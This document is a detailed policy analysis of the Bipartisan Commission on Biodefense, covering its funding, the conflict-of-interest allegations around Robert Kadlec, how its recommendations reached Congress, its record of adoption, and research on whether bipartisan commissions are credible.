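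Open Philanthropy funded the panel anyway and left it a good deal of freedom. When the 2016 grant was awarded, the panel had not yet chosen the three to five recommendations it would concentrate on, and Open Philanthropy listed this as its main concern. A funder that meant to dictate the agenda would have settled that question first. Still, the panel knew what its funder cared about and would eventually need another grant.

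Open Philanthropy's preference for pandemic threats also set it apart from some of the corporate donors. Emergent, Elusys and PharmAthene had anthrax products to sell, so pleasing them would have meant emphasising anthrax over the contagious diseases that Open Philanthropy prioritised. Having donors with different interests offers some protection from any one donor's influence, but less when one of them gives nearly $19 million.

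In September 2016, a month after the second grant, Moskovitz and Tuna announced that they would give $20 million to help elect Hillary Clinton and other Democrats, and Moskovitz has remained a major Democratic donor. Their political donations were separate from Open Philanthropy's grants, and its published reasons for supporting the commission have nothing to do with party. But since 2015 the commission has depended on a fortune that has also paid for campaigns against the current leader of the Republican Party. This probably weakens its claim to balance more than any of its hosts does, including New Venture Fund.

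Open Philanthropy has also been one of the largest private funders of work on AI risk. It grouped biosecurity and AI together as global catastrophic risks. In a list of grants that also includes the commission, it filed $2.32 million for Global Shield, which campaigns on such risks, under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI".

This connection is rather weak for the biodefense commission. Its one brief on AI supplements an earlier report on technology, and AI's uses in biology would have given any biodefense group reason to address AI by 2026. The connection would matter more for a commission on AI risk, whose founders would probably apply to the same funder. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, one of the companies whose regulation such a commission would have to discuss.

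### Robert Kadlec and Emergent

The most serious conflict-of-interest allegations about anyone connected with the commission concern Robert Kadlec, its founding staff director. Emergent BioSolutions hired him as a consultant in February 2012. According to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (2021), a memorandum by House Democratic staff, the company agreed to pay him $120,000 a year for three years to advise on biosecurity and biodefense abroad and to approach senior officials in Saudi Arabia and other countries.

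Kadlec had other links to the industry. In 2012 he founded a biodefense company, East West Protection, with Emergent's founder, Fuad El-Hibri, according to a letter from six Democratic senators published by the Office of Senator Baldwin (2020). Kadlec sold his share to El-Hibri in January 2015. According to The Intercept's *Federal Whistleblower Says Boss Pushed Him to Purchase Drugs* (2020), Kadlec consulted for more than a dozen companies before he joined the health department in 2017, and Bavarian Nordic was also a client.

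Emergent's last annual work order for Kadlec dates from February 2014, and the panel first met that December, so the company was apparently still paying him while he directed the panel's staff. Emergent also gave the panel money, though the date of the gift isn't public. Kadlec left for a job with the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2015, before the panel published its report.

In August 2017 Kadlec became assistant secretary for preparedness and response at the health department, where his office bought Emergent's vaccines. The *Washington Post* reported on his history with the company in May 2020, and Talking Points Memo's *Government Stockpile Secretary Under Scrutiny For Business Ties To Pharma* summarises the story. Four days after Trump nominated Kadlec, Emergent acquired the rights to a smallpox vaccine from the government's previous supplier. Once in office, Kadlec pressed for a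 larger supply. Under a new ten-year deal, the price the government paid rose from $4.27 to $9.44 a dose. Kadlec had also answered "none" to a question on a Senate questionnaire about recent business relationships that might create a conflict.

Kadlec told the *Post* that his guidance on all contracts was to get "the best value and most protection for the American people". According to Roll Call's *Trump health official’s approach to contracts faces scrutiny*, his department said that he would update his ethics disclosure. The department also defended a group of contracts that Rick Bright, a former head of the federal agency for medical countermeasures, had challenged in a whistleblower complaint. It said that career contracting officers had handled them. This defense did little to address concerns about Emergent, because Bright's complaint had not mentioned Kadlec's connection to the company.

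An ethics pledge had also kept Kadlec away from former clients' contracts for two years, according to Roll Call. The pledge expired in 2019, and Emergent announced the ten-year contract that September, roughly two years after he took office. Kadlec may have waited until the rules allowed him to take part, or officials under him may have been preparing the purchase all along. The timing is consistent with either.

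House investigators examined Emergent after its Baltimore factory contaminated up to 15 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine. Their memorandum lists three large awards to the company from Kadlec's time in office: $261 million for anthrax vaccine in 2019, $2 billion for smallpox vaccine the same year (the *Post* valued this contract at $2.8 billion), and about $650 million for Covid-19 manufacturing in 2020. It also states that Kadlec later acknowledged that the manufacturing agreements had been a risky decision.

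Senator Elizabeth Warren returned to the subject in November 2025, after Trump nominated Kadlec for a senior job at the Pentagon. In a letter to him, she raised his failure to disclose the consulting fees and asked him to clarify his part in the smallpox contract, which she dated to 2017, and to explain how he would prevent "cronyism and backroom dealing" in the new post (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Presses Trump Pentagon Nominee to Explain Record*, 2025). Her office accused him of steering contracts to a former client. The Senate still confirmed him, and in March 2026 he spoke as an assistant secretary of war responsible for policy on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons (Tune, *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout*, 2026).

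Most of these accusers are Democrats, and a Republican president appointed Kadlec both times, so the dispute has a partisan side. But the consulting payments are well documented, because the House staff had the signed agreement and the yearly work orders. The claim that the payments affected his decisions in office remains an allegation.

None of this is direct evidence about the commission's advice. The contracts came years after Kadlec had left, and the House memorandum does not mention the panel. Only the overlap in 2014 and 2015 reflects on the commission, because the panel's first staff director was then taking money from a company that stood to gain a great deal from higher biodefense spending. The panel's 2015 report lists only his name, title and medical degree, and it should have disclosed the payments so that readers could weigh them.

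### Does the advice favour the donors?

Some of the advice would have helped the companies. In its 2015 report, the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense called on the government to "fully fund and incentivize" work on medical countermeasures and to remove bureaucratic obstacles to it. The panel also called for predictable, multi-year funding for all biodefense programmes. The government is nearly the only customer for a company that makes an anthrax vaccine, so both proposals were worth money to several donors.

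Countermeasures are a noticeable part of the report but do not dominate it. They account for three of the 17 topics in its main chapters and a little over a fifth of the pages. Only one of the first ten recommendations is mainly about them. The others deal with the Vice President's role, a coordinating council, a national strategy, budgets, oversight by Congress, intelligence, animal health, tracing the source of an attack and cleaning up after one. Emergent and SIGA would seem to gain little from putting the FBI in charge of a forensic laboratory or from a national system for reporting animal diseases.

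A few proposals could even have hurt the donors. The panel wanted the government to assess the history and value of its biodefense spending and to analyse that budget across all agencies. Such reviews might have led officials to question an expensive vaccine contract.

The commission's more recent proposals also vary in how much they would benefit its donors. In 2024 it published *Box the Pox*, a report on reducing the risk from smallpox and related viruses. The American stockpile of smallpox vaccines and drugs comes largely from Emergent, Bavarian Nordic and SIGA, all past donors, so almost any report urging the government to take smallpox more seriously is good for their business. By contrast, the commission's 2026 proposals on toxins, such as hiring more food inspectors, would bring these companies little or no business.

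The published record of gifts, jobs and recommendations shows that some donors had an interest in the result and were close to the people who wrote the advice, but not whether they influenced it. Vaccines and drugs are a large part of any defence against disease, and a panel with no industry money would have written about them too. Smallpox is also a fair subject, given the forgotten vials found in 2014. Showing influence would take stronger evidence, such as a draft that changed after a donor complained, or a recommendation for one company's product over a better one.

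There is still an appearance of conflict, and Greenwood's case is in some ways worse than Kadlec's. Kadlec was on the staff and left before the report was finished. Greenwood was a full member who questioned witnesses and helped decide the recommendations while running the trade association for the companies that would benefit. He was still running it in March 2020, when the commission's announcement of its new grant described him only as a former representative. Everyone in the field knew where he worked, so the commission is very unlikely to have meant to hide it. But a reader outside the field would have assumed he was a retired politician with no stake in the matter.

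Vaccine companies sell to administrations of both parties, so their donations raise a different problem from partisan money. A Democrat and a Republican can both overlook the same donor's influence, and pairing them doesn't correct this. The commission could answer much of the criticism by publishing the date and amount of every gift, along with its members' current employers. Outsiders could then check, for example, whether SIGA, Emergent or Bavarian Nordic was donating while the commission worked on smallpox.

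## How does its advice reach the government, and what has come of it?

The commission cannot order anyone to act, so it depends on people in office to adopt its advice, and it tries to reach them mainly through Congress. Commissioners testify, sympathetic members turn some recommendations into bills or budget lines, and staff follow up with the officials who would carry them out. By January 2021, on the commission's own count, the government had finished three of the 87 action items in the 2015 Blueprint and had made some effort on about three-quarters of them. It is much less certain how much of this the commission caused, because auditors, earlier commissions and members of Congress had asked for many of the same things.

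### From the report to the hearing room

The panel wrote the 2015 Blueprint so that a committee could act on it with little further work. The Blueprint broke each recommendation into action items, named the official or body responsible for each, and estimated whether the work would take one, three or five years. It also proposed hearings for Congress to hold. In testimony printed in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Assessing the State of Our Nation's Biodefense* (2016), Ridge told senators that the panel took this approach because four studies since 2001 had dealt at least partly with biological weapons and not much had changed.

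Ridge and Lieberman gave that testimony on the afternoon of October 28, 2015, a few hours after the panel released its report. The committee was a friendly audience. Lieberman had once chaired it, and its senior Democrat, Tom Carper, had entered the House in the same class as Ridge and had run Lieberman's presidential campaign in Delaware. The Republican chairman, Ron Johnson, had read an advance copy of the report and counted about 11 of the 15 proposed hearings as meant for his committee. Both witnesses asked the senators to become "champions" of whichever recommendations they liked.

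The Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense included this hearing in a two-page list of its impact up to the spring of 2016, along with three more at which its members testified:

| Date | Committee | Witnesses from the panel |
|---|---|---|
| October 28, 2015 | Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Lieberman and Ridge |
| November 3, 2015 | House Homeland Security | Lieberman and Ridge |
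| February 3, 2016 | House Armed Services, subcommittee on emerging threats | Wainstein and Parker |
| February 12, 2016 | House Energy and Commerce, subcommittee on oversight | Shalala and Greenwood |

Republicans controlled both chambers at the time, so all four invitations came from committees chaired by Republicans. At three of the hearings, the panel sent one witness from each party, counting Lieberman as a Democrat. It also drew on old connections, since Greenwood had once chaired the subcommittee that heard him and Shalala, and Lieberman had chaired the Senate committee.

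The commission also had less visible contacts around the time of the hearings. On the day Wainstein testified, he met Susan Brooks, then a House member, to discuss possible legislation. Commission staff spoke at meetings of the Institute of Medicine and at an industry conference on vaccines. The commission later had a policy specialist named Robert Bradley, apparently the same person who had worked for the Democrats on Johnson's committee at the time of the first hearing. Someone with that background would know which aides to call and when a committee was drafting a bill.

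The impact list is useful evidence of the panel's access, but weak evidence of its influence. The panel reports that its press conference generated 129,462,196 "media impressions", an estimate of how many times people could have seen a story, not how many read one. It also counts as an impact the doubling, in fiscal 2016, of the main fund for buying medical countermeasures. But the White House had made its fiscal 2016 budget request months before the Blueprint existed, because presidents send their requests to Congress early in the preceding year.

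Two bills on the list were also introduced before the Blueprint came out. In January 2016 Brooks and Anna Eshoo cited the panel in a letter asking colleagues to support one of them, their bill on public health emergencies. That March a Senate committee approved the other, a bill on medical countermeasures that matched two of the panel's action items. The panel may have helped gather votes for these bills, but it did not come up with them, and it could have taken some of its ideas from the members of Congress and aides who were writing them.

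The panel had asked for champions, and it later recruited three people on the list as commissioners: Brooks, Eshoo and Fred Upton. Upton had cited the panel in a March 2016 newspaper article about the Zika virus, when he chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee.

The commission still works this way. The Atlantic Council publishes proposals for congressional hearings that cover all 36 recommendations in the 2024 Blueprint. Offering these takes few resources and makes sense, because committee aides have little time and a ready-made hearing saves them much of the preparation. But a hearing only presents an idea to members, who may then do nothing about it.

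### The Vice President

The panel's first recommendation was to put the Vice President in charge of biodefense, and its fate shows how far good access can take a proposal. The panel hadn't discussed the idea with Joe Biden, then Vice President. Lieberman told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that he had notified Biden's chief of staff and sent over a copy of the report the previous afternoon. Carper offered to contact Biden that week and asked the two witnesses to rehearse the conversation with him. Lieberman hoped Biden would be "intrigued".

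Some parts of the plan were still vague. Johnson asked how the single biodefense budget would work, and whether the Vice President would hold the money and distribute it to departments. Lieberman admitted that the panel "did not dig down on that". Ridge suggested that departments would prepare their budgets as usual and the Vice President would then adjust them to fit a national strategy. He drew on his experience with Dick Cheney, whose support he thought had been essential to creating an office for detecting nuclear material. But Cheney was an unusually powerful Vice President, and the permanent arrangement the panel proposed would also have to work under weaker ones.

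The proposal also depended almost entirely on the President adopting it, because the panel had decided, after some legal research, that Congress probably could not assign this job to the Vice President by law. The panel's strongest asset, its standing with congressional committees, was therefore of limited use.

Still, the committee's leaders helped the panel, a private group, get a good hearing at the White House. On December 16, 2015, Biden met Lieberman, a former Democratic vice-presidential nominee; Ridge, a former Republican cabinet secretary; Johnson, the committee's Republican chairman; and Carper, a Democratic senator. Six weeks later, Biden's staff and National Security Council staff met the panel's staff to discuss the policy further.

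The Obama administration considered the idea but instead set up a directorate for global health security and biodefense inside the National Security Council, according to *Biodefense in Crisis* (2021), the Commission's review of what became of its 2015 recommendations. The Commission's pressure may have contributed, but the Ebola epidemic had already given the White House a strong reason to create such an office. The Trump administration later abolished the directorate in a reorganisation, and President Biden brought it back.

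Covid-19 was a partial test of the original idea. On February 26, 2020, President Trump put Vice President Mike Pence in charge of the response, and Pence added four more cabinet secretaries and the heads of several health agencies to the White House task force. But he took charge a month after the task force had first met, with no detailed national plan and no authority over biodefense in general. The commission judged the federal response in late 2020 to be ineffective. Its supporters can argue that Pence started too late and had too little authority. Sceptics can reply that vice-presidential leadership tends to work this way, because a Vice President has only the authority and attention the President allows.

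In 2021 the commission still called the Vice President the ideal choice, but it acknowledged that the idea had not appealed to Obama or Trump and that the National Security Council might be the second-best option. It asked instead for a deputy national security adviser who would work only on biodefense and be overseen by the Vice President. This compromise was more realistic, and an earlier one would probably have had a better chance while the Obama White House was deciding what to do.

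### Three per cent or seventy-five?

In the same 2021 review, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense graded all 87 action items from the first Blueprint. It had said in 2015 that the government could carry out every recommendation within five years.

| Commission's grade, January 2021 | Action items | Share of 87 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 3 | 3.4% |
| Partial action | 56 | 64.4% |
| Emergency action in response to Covid-19 | 6 | 6.9% |
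| No action | 22 | 25.3% |

A critic and an admirer could each cite a correct figure, because the government had carried out only 3 per cent of the commission's advice but had acted on 75 per cent of it (the 65 items in the first three rows). The second figure falls to 68 per cent without the emergency measures, which the commission itself warned might not last.

The three completed items are fairly modest. Congress restored the federal medical countermeasures agency's authority to negotiate its own contracts. A presidential memorandum required departments to report their biodefense programmes and spending every year. And Congress funded a network of animal health laboratories at the level set in law.

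That third achievement may not have lasted. The panel had already listed it as done in fiscal 2016. Congress raised the authorised level to $30 million in 2018, but the network received about $16.8 million in regular funding in fiscal 2019. Congress had also created a separate agricultural security fund that the network could draw on, which may be why the commission kept it marked as done. Congress decides on funding every year, so a budget item can't be permanently complete.

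The largest category, partial action, covers very different amounts of progress. In one item, the commission asked the government to include the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in planning how to clean up after a biological attack. It found no sign that this had happened, yet graded the item as partial. In another, it asked for health monitoring of people exposed to dangerous germs. It wrote that the Vice President and Congress had not required this, but again graded the item as partial. If these two items were counted as no action, 54 items would have partial action and 24 would have none, and the share with some action would drop to 72 per cent.

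Other grades were strict. Congress gave state and local health departments $695 million for emergency preparedness in fiscal 2021, $10 million more than the authorised amount. The commission had asked for at least the authorised amount, yet it recorded only partial action. It also gave a partial grade for the national biodefense strategy, which it called the government's most notable response to its advice elsewhere in the same review. The strategy existed, but the plan for carrying out its goals was too thin. So the commission did not simply inflate its grades to look influential. It had a reason to grade generously, to look effective, and a reason to grade strictly, to show that its work was still needed.

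Counting items also gives them equal weight. Returning contracting power to one agency counts as much as putting the Vice President in charge of the whole field. The commission did not publish weights, and any it chose would be open to argument.

Some of the 22 items saw no action because agencies had considered the advice and disagreed. For example, the panel wanted the government to give emergency workers and their families kits of medicine to keep at home. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) studied the idea and rejected it for two serious reasons. Careless use of antibiotics could produce resistant bacteria, and children or pets might get at the drugs. The agency looked for other ways to get medicine to emergency workers quickly, such as storing it in pharmacies.

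The commission's standards could also change. In 2015 it wanted a senior intelligence official to work solely on biological threats. Dan Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, thought this unnecessary because the official responsible for weapons of mass destruction already covered biological ones. In 2021 the commission complained that this arrangement had done little to clarify who was responsible. Congress later added "biosecurity" to the name of that official's centre and made its director the lead for biodefense. George (2023), in *Statement for the Record*, praised this as "decisive action" on the recommendation, although the director still covered other weapons as well. The new title may have given the director more authority, but the result was closer to Coats's position than to the commission's.

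George also reported progress since the 2021 count. In January 2023 the White House budget office released its first analysis of biodefense spending across the government, as Congress had required in the defense act for fiscal 2021. At the 2015 hearing, Lieberman had complained that the panel had to get its estimate of that spending, about $6 billion a year, from researchers at the University of Pittsburgh because the government did not publish one.

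Comparing scores over time is difficult because the list keeps changing. *Biodefense Indicators*, a review the commission published a year after the first Blueprint, covered only the items that the commission had expected the government to finish within one year. The 2021 review added a dozen new items. The 2024 Blueprint then replaced the original list with 185 items, or about five for each recommendation, up from fewer than three in 2015. A lower percentage on the new list would not necessarily mean that the commission had become less effective, and splitting one successful proposal into several small steps would easily raise the percentage.

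### The national biodefense strategy

The commission's best claim to have changed policy is the national biodefense strategy. In 2015 the commission recommended that the government replace its scattered policies with one document covering deliberate, accidental and natural biological threats. Senator Ron Johnson introduced a bill to require one the following year, and Congress put the requirement into the defense authorization act for fiscal 2017. The law gave the work to the departments of defense, health, homeland security and agriculture, although the commission had wanted the Vice President to do it. The Trump White House published the strategy in September 2018.

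The sequence fits the commission's account of its influence. Johnson had chaired the first hearing on the Blueprint and had gone with the co-chairs to see Biden, and his bill followed within a year. The project also continued when the White House changed parties. President Obama signed the defense act, President Trump's staff wrote the strategy, and the Biden administration revised it in October 2022.

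But the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense was far from alone in wanting a plan. The 2004 presidential directive on biodefense had tried to do much the same thing, and GAO had pointed to the lack of central direction years earlier. The panel's 2015 report cited two earlier national commissions whose warnings had not been enough, including the one on the September 11 attacks. After Ebola, Congress might well have demanded some kind of plan without being asked.

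The panel deserves credit for turning a familiar complaint into a specific request and for finding a chairman who would put it into a bill. It probably got the strategy written sooner and made it cover more, though the government might eventually have written one anyway.

The commission may have influenced the next stage more through a person than through a report. Robert Kadlec, a founder of the panel and its first staff director, was the health department's assistant secretary for preparedness and response. Under the 2018 plan, the holder of that post ran the team coordinating the strategy, so Kadlec was now responsible for carrying out one of the panel's main recommendations. When the commission described the team's work in 2021, it gave his title but not his name.

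The work still went badly. Kadlec's team was supposed to finish its first assessment of federal biodefense programmes by June 15, 2019, but the assessment did not reach the White House until December 2020, most of a year into the Covid-19 pandemic. A proposal for holding departments to their tasks was due in late 2019, but the administration never released it. The strategy's implementation plan had goals but no timetable, and it mostly did not assign specific jobs to individual departments.

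In a 2020 review ordered by Congress, GAO found the structure promising but concluded that no one had clear authority over the departments' decisions and budgets. This supported the commission's case against putting one department in charge. The defense act for fiscal 2021 then required the departments to add roles, responsibilities and goals to the plan. GAO's finding carries particular weight because GAO, unlike the commission, was not evaluating a response to its own proposal.

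### The bioforensics centre

A bioforensics laboratory analyses germs as evidence, for example to trace the anthrax in a contaminated letter to its source. The main federal one is the National Bioforensics Analysis Center, part of a Department of Homeland Security laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. In 2015 the panel recommended that Congress put the FBI in charge of the centre, because the FBI used it most and would have to defend its findings in court.

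In September 2018 the two agencies signed an agreement that did much of this. The FBI took over the centre's daily operations, Homeland Security kept responsibility for the building, and they shared the costs. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense graded this as partial because Congress had not changed the law. That grade is reasonable, since an agreement between agencies is easier to undo than a statute.

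The recommendation may have had little to do with the change. President Trump's budget for fiscal 2018 had proposed closing the entire laboratory that contains the centre. Congress refused and asked for a report on what the laboratory did and who used it. The White House budget office then directed the two agencies to make their agreement. Budget officials could see without the commission's help that Homeland Security was paying for work done mostly for someone else, and having the FBI share the bill was an obvious way to save the centre while cutting the department's costs.

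The panel may have made that solution easier to think of, since it had published a reasoned case for it three years earlier, but the commission's review contains no evidence of this. Without a document or witness from the budget office to show that officials used the panel's argument, it is fair to conclude only that the government did roughly what the commission advised, perhaps for its own reasons.

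The transfer also left the larger problem unsolved. The panel wanted a formal process for deciding who was responsible for an outbreak and giving that judgement to the President. In 2021 the commission found that no action had been taken on this, and in February 2023 George was still asking Congress for such a process. She told a House subcommittee that assigning responsibility was too serious to leave to "a loose set of occasional federal players", because the American response to a biological attack could include nuclear weapons.

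### BioWatch

BioWatch, a Homeland Security programme launched in 2003, samples the air in large cities for signs of a biological attack. Staff have to collect filters from the samplers and take them to a laboratory, so a result can come hours or even days after people have breathed in the germs.

Lieberman criticised the programme in testimony to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, which oversees the Department of Homeland Security and which he had once chaired. He called the programme's technology old and said the government was wasting money on it. The military was developing much better detectors to protect troops, and he wanted Homeland Security to borrow from that work.

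Critics of BioWatch had also largely won the argument by the time he joined it. Homeland Security had cancelled an expensive new version in 2014, and in the autumn of 2015 GAO advised the department not to upgrade the existing system until it could establish what the equipment could detect. If expert agreement were enough to end a programme, the BioWatch recommendation should have been one of the easiest for the government to accept.

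The department instead started a new project, Biodetection 2021, to find a replacement. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense welcomed this as a sign that officials had heard its concerns, but it saw no clear requirements for the new technology and doubted the testing methods. In 2021, with the old samplers still running, the commission went further. It asked the White House to remove BioWatch from future budgets and Congress to stop funding it until a proven replacement existed, with the money going to research at national laboratories and universities.

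Officials may be reluctant to switch off the detectors partly because doing so shortly before an attack could ruin their careers. Keeping a weak system costs money every year but causes little public anger. Participating cities would also lose equipment and federal support immediately, and no better system yet exists to replace it. A bipartisan group could help by sharing the blame for such a decision, but its members no longer hold office and would not face the consequences.

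The failure is little guide to how persuasive the commission was, since GAO had no more success with its own evidence. It suggests that the government finds it easier to write a new strategy than to give up a programme. The same was true elsewhere on the list. By 2021 departments were reporting their spending each year, but Congress had not agreed to fund biodefense programmes for several years at a time, and its 31 committees with some responsibility for biodefense had no shared plan for overseeing it.

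### Would the advice have helped against Covid-19?

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense presented Covid-19 as proof that it had been right. It wrote that the country would have been much better prepared if the government had fully adopted its 2015 Blueprint, and claimed that its recommendations would have "greatly assisted" in keeping the disease from becoming a pandemic.

The larger claim is hard to believe, because the virus was spreading in other countries before the American government had to respond, and most of the Blueprint concerned American agencies, hospitals and budgets. The commission was more cautious a few pages later, when it wrote that nobody will ever know what difference the national strategy would have made if the government had carried it out.

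The more limited claim is plausible, more so for some recommendations than for others. The panel had asked for a national system that sorted hospitals by their ability to treat dangerous infections. Without one, small rural hospitals filled up in 2020, and no central office could find beds elsewhere for their patients. The panel had also wanted the government to place emergency supplies in well-prepared cities in advance. The CDC had tried this with one city, but sent only antibiotics, which do not work against a virus. Moving supplies closer to patients would not have helped much unless the government had also bought enough of the right ones.

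Vaccines are a more awkward case for the commission. It had called for investment in technologies that scientists could quickly adapt to a new disease, and it thought that doing this earlier might have produced a coronavirus vaccine sooner. But the United States had vaccines within a year, through an emergency programme that the commission praised for beating the most optimistic forecasts. The country did best on vaccines even though the government had left them until the last moment, and it was helped by billions of dollars that Congress would probably not have approved in an ordinary year.

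Covid-19 also affected Congress far more than the commission had on its own. The commission counted 17 biodefense hearings in 2017 and 2018, when it was holding meetings, publishing reports and offering committees its help. In the next two years there were 50, the great majority of them about the pandemic.

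## Does pairing the parties make advice more credible?

A pandemic does far more than any panel to make Congress act, so the commission's two-party membership can make a difference only when a committee has room for one more subject, or when members already want to act and need a proposal both parties can accept. There are good theoretical reasons to expect it to help in those cases, but the evidence is weaker because researchers have mostly studied either official commissions, which nearly always include both parties, or the reactions of ordinary voters.

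### Why agreement between opponents persuades

An endorsement is informative only if the endorser might have refused it. Suppose a member of Congress thinks a proposal is equally likely to be good or bad, and suspects that a bad one would be a favour to Republicans. Advisers from either party would endorse a good proposal nine times in ten. A Republican adviser would endorse a bad one six times in ten, and a Democrat only once in ten. A Republican's endorsement raises the chance that the proposal is good from 50 to 60 per cent. A second Republican with the same loyalties and information adds almost nothing. But if a Democrat also endorses it after judging it independently, the chance rises to 93 per cent.

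Vijay Krishna and John Morgan reached a similar result in a formal model of expert advice published in 2001. In their model, a decision-maker never gains from consulting a second expert biased in the same direction as the first, but always gains if the second is biased in the opposite direction.

Agreement across parties also helps protect politicians from criticism. A Republican senator who votes for a spending increase can tell angry constituents that Tom Ridge recommended it, and a Democrat can cite Donna Shalala. This works even if the senator has learned nothing new about the proposal. In *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, a 2011 book on national security commissions, the political scientist Jordan Tama argues that officials take a unanimous report from a prestigious, independent and politically diverse panel as a sign that its proposals are both sound and politically safe. He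 also thinks that most commissions get their influence more from this political credibility than from specialist knowledge.

The argument depends on each endorser being trusted by people who would otherwise object. President Obama's 2010 fiscal commission had a Democratic co-chair, Erskine Bowles, who had been President Clinton's chief of staff, and a Republican one, the former senator Alan Simpson. Progressives still opposed their plan, which Tama's *In Defense of Blue Ribbon Commissions*, in Democracy Journal, connected to a long tradition of progressive scepticism about such panels. Many progressives also objected to the proposed cuts to Social Security, and the fact that Bowles was a Democrat did little to reassure them. The biodefense commission has a similar problem on the Republican side, since most of its Republican members have publicly opposed Trump.

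A joint endorsement is also informative only if the two parties might have disagreed. Suppose whoever chose the Democrat in the example above wanted someone agreeable, who would go along with half of the bad proposals that the Republican supported. Their joint endorsement would then raise the chance that the proposal is good to only 73 per cent. The biodefense commission recruits people with a record of working across party lines and publishes no votes or dissents, so a sceptical reader could reasonably discount its endorsements in the same way.

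Official commissions deserve some of the same discount. In *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2011), Tama wrote that more than two-thirds of the commissions he studied issued unanimous reports, and he gave several reasons. Former officials have fewer partisan battles to fight than serving ones. Commissioners spend dozens of hours together in private, and some become friends. They also know that a divided report will have less influence, whereas a legislator on a committee can gain publicity by dissenting. Slade Gorton, a Republican on the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks, recalled that members' ties to each other came to matter more than their outside ties, and that he and others chose not to write minority opinions.

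Friendships like these make agreement easier to reach but less informative, because Gorton and his colleagues may have persuaded one another with good arguments or may have conceded points they would have contested elsewhere. Members can also reach unanimity by leaving out whatever divides them. Their report then contains what both parties could accept, which may not be what the country most needs.

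### What predicted whether governments took the advice?

Tama's book covers all 51 official national security commissions that reported between 1981 and the end of 2006. He identified the recommendations that each report emphasised most and checked whether the government had adopted them, fully or partly, within two years. He later extended the data to 55 commissions. Tama and Kirchhoff (2019), in *What Makes Commissions Successful*, a memo written for a new congressional commission on AI, gave these results:

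| Type of commission | Key recommendations fully adopted | Partly adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formed after a disaster or scandal | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| Formed without one | 31% | 17% | 52% |

The difference is large, but not all of it is due to the commissions' own influence. A disaster makes officials want change, and they might have adopted many of the same reforms without a commission. Tama addressed this with statistical controls and interview-based case studies.

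One of Tama's better cases is the commission on intelligence about Iraqi weapons, led by Charles Robb, a Democratic former senator, and Laurence Silberman, a judge appointed by a Republican president. President Bush created it in 2004, largely to relieve political pressure before an election. Its unanimous report contained 74 proposals, including one to combine the FBI's intelligence and counterterrorism work in a single service. Robert Mueller, the FBI's director, opposed this, but Bush overruled him. Officials from the FBI and the Justice Department told Tama that the reorganisation happened because of the report. This is stronger evidence of influence than anything known about the biodefense commission, because people who had resisted the change attributed it to the report.

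The White House also did much to get the proposals adopted. Bush's homeland security adviser, Frances Townsend, met agency heads repeatedly and pressed them to carry out proposals they disliked. The biodefense commission had no one in that role. It wanted the Vice President to enforce its recommendations, but the job went to a health department with little power over other departments.

Besides a crisis, Tama found that two other conditions made adoption more likely: the executive branch, rather than Congress, had created the commission, and its mandate was narrow. None of the three conditions concerns the balance between the parties. Tama treats bipartisanship as part of what makes commissions credible, but nearly every commission in the data set includes both parties. Measuring how much bipartisanship contributes would require comparing them with a reasonable number of one-party panels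 on similar subjects.

His result for executive commissions suggests that political diversity has a drawback. He thinks these commissions do better partly because presidents appoint them faster and partly because their members are less polarised, which helps them agree while people still want reform. A panel needs enough disagreement to make its consensus impressive, but not so much that it can't reach one. The biodefense commission, with its moderates and former colleagues, has clearly put more weight on reaching agreement than on political diversity.

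Two economic commissions of 2010 show what can go wrong. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission had six members appointed by Democrats and four by Republicans, and according to Just Security, it adopted its final report along party lines. Charles Blahous, an economist who had worked in the Bush White House, saw the commission miss its deadline and wrote that it was "essentially disintegrating". But in *How to Run a Successful Commission (or Not)*, he praised the Bowles–Simpson commission, where 11 of the 18 members voted for the final plan. Tama thought that the split vote had weakened the plan, and that it was predictable because 12 of the members were serving legislators under pressure from their parties. Tama's view has held up better, since the plan never became law, although 64 senators signed a letter supporting something like it.

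#### How good are the measures?

Tama also measured influence by asking people who had served on commissions, and officials who dealt with the same issues, to rate each panel's effect on policy from one to five. The median rating was 2.95. The September 11 commission scored highest, at 4.61, even though Congress had created it and given it a broad mandate, both of which should have reduced its influence. It followed a crisis, issued a unanimous report, and had members who kept lobbying after their official work ended.

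The ratings are fairly weak evidence. Each commission's score came from between two and twenty interviews, with a median of six. In a set of reviews of the book (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues 2012, *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*), the intelligence scholar Loch Johnson compared two commissions. Paul Bremer's terrorism commission scored 3.08, although the government adopted none of its main recommendations in the following year and a half. The Aspin–Brown commission on intelligence scored 2.78, although Johnson thought it had brought about several useful changes inside the agencies. Johnson had worked for Aspin–Brown and was defending it, but his point about the small number of interviews is sound. *U.S. National Security Commissions, 1981-2009* (Tama 2013), the public archive of Tama's data, lists a response rate of 79 per cent, which is good but can't make up for having so few possible judges.

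The answer also depends on whether success means adoption or implementation. Tama counts a reform as a success when the government adopts it, even if officials later carry it out badly, because most commissions have disbanded by then. Amy Zegart, who studied the intelligence commissions of the decade before September 11, 2001, required implementation and found that they achieved very little. Tama replied to the reviewers that her stricter standard explained part of the difference, and that the commissions she studied worked in a decade without a major crisis. The biodefense commission has to meet Zegart's standard, because it never disbanded and promised to keep monitoring what the government did.

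Zegart's earlier article, *Blue Ribbons, Black Boxes* (2004), is about why presidents appoint commissions and was not designed to measure whether recommendations are adopted. She distinguished between panels meant to win over the public, panels that inform officials, and panels that build agreement among competing groups. A panel of the last kind could succeed by ending a dispute, even if its recommendations were ordinary.

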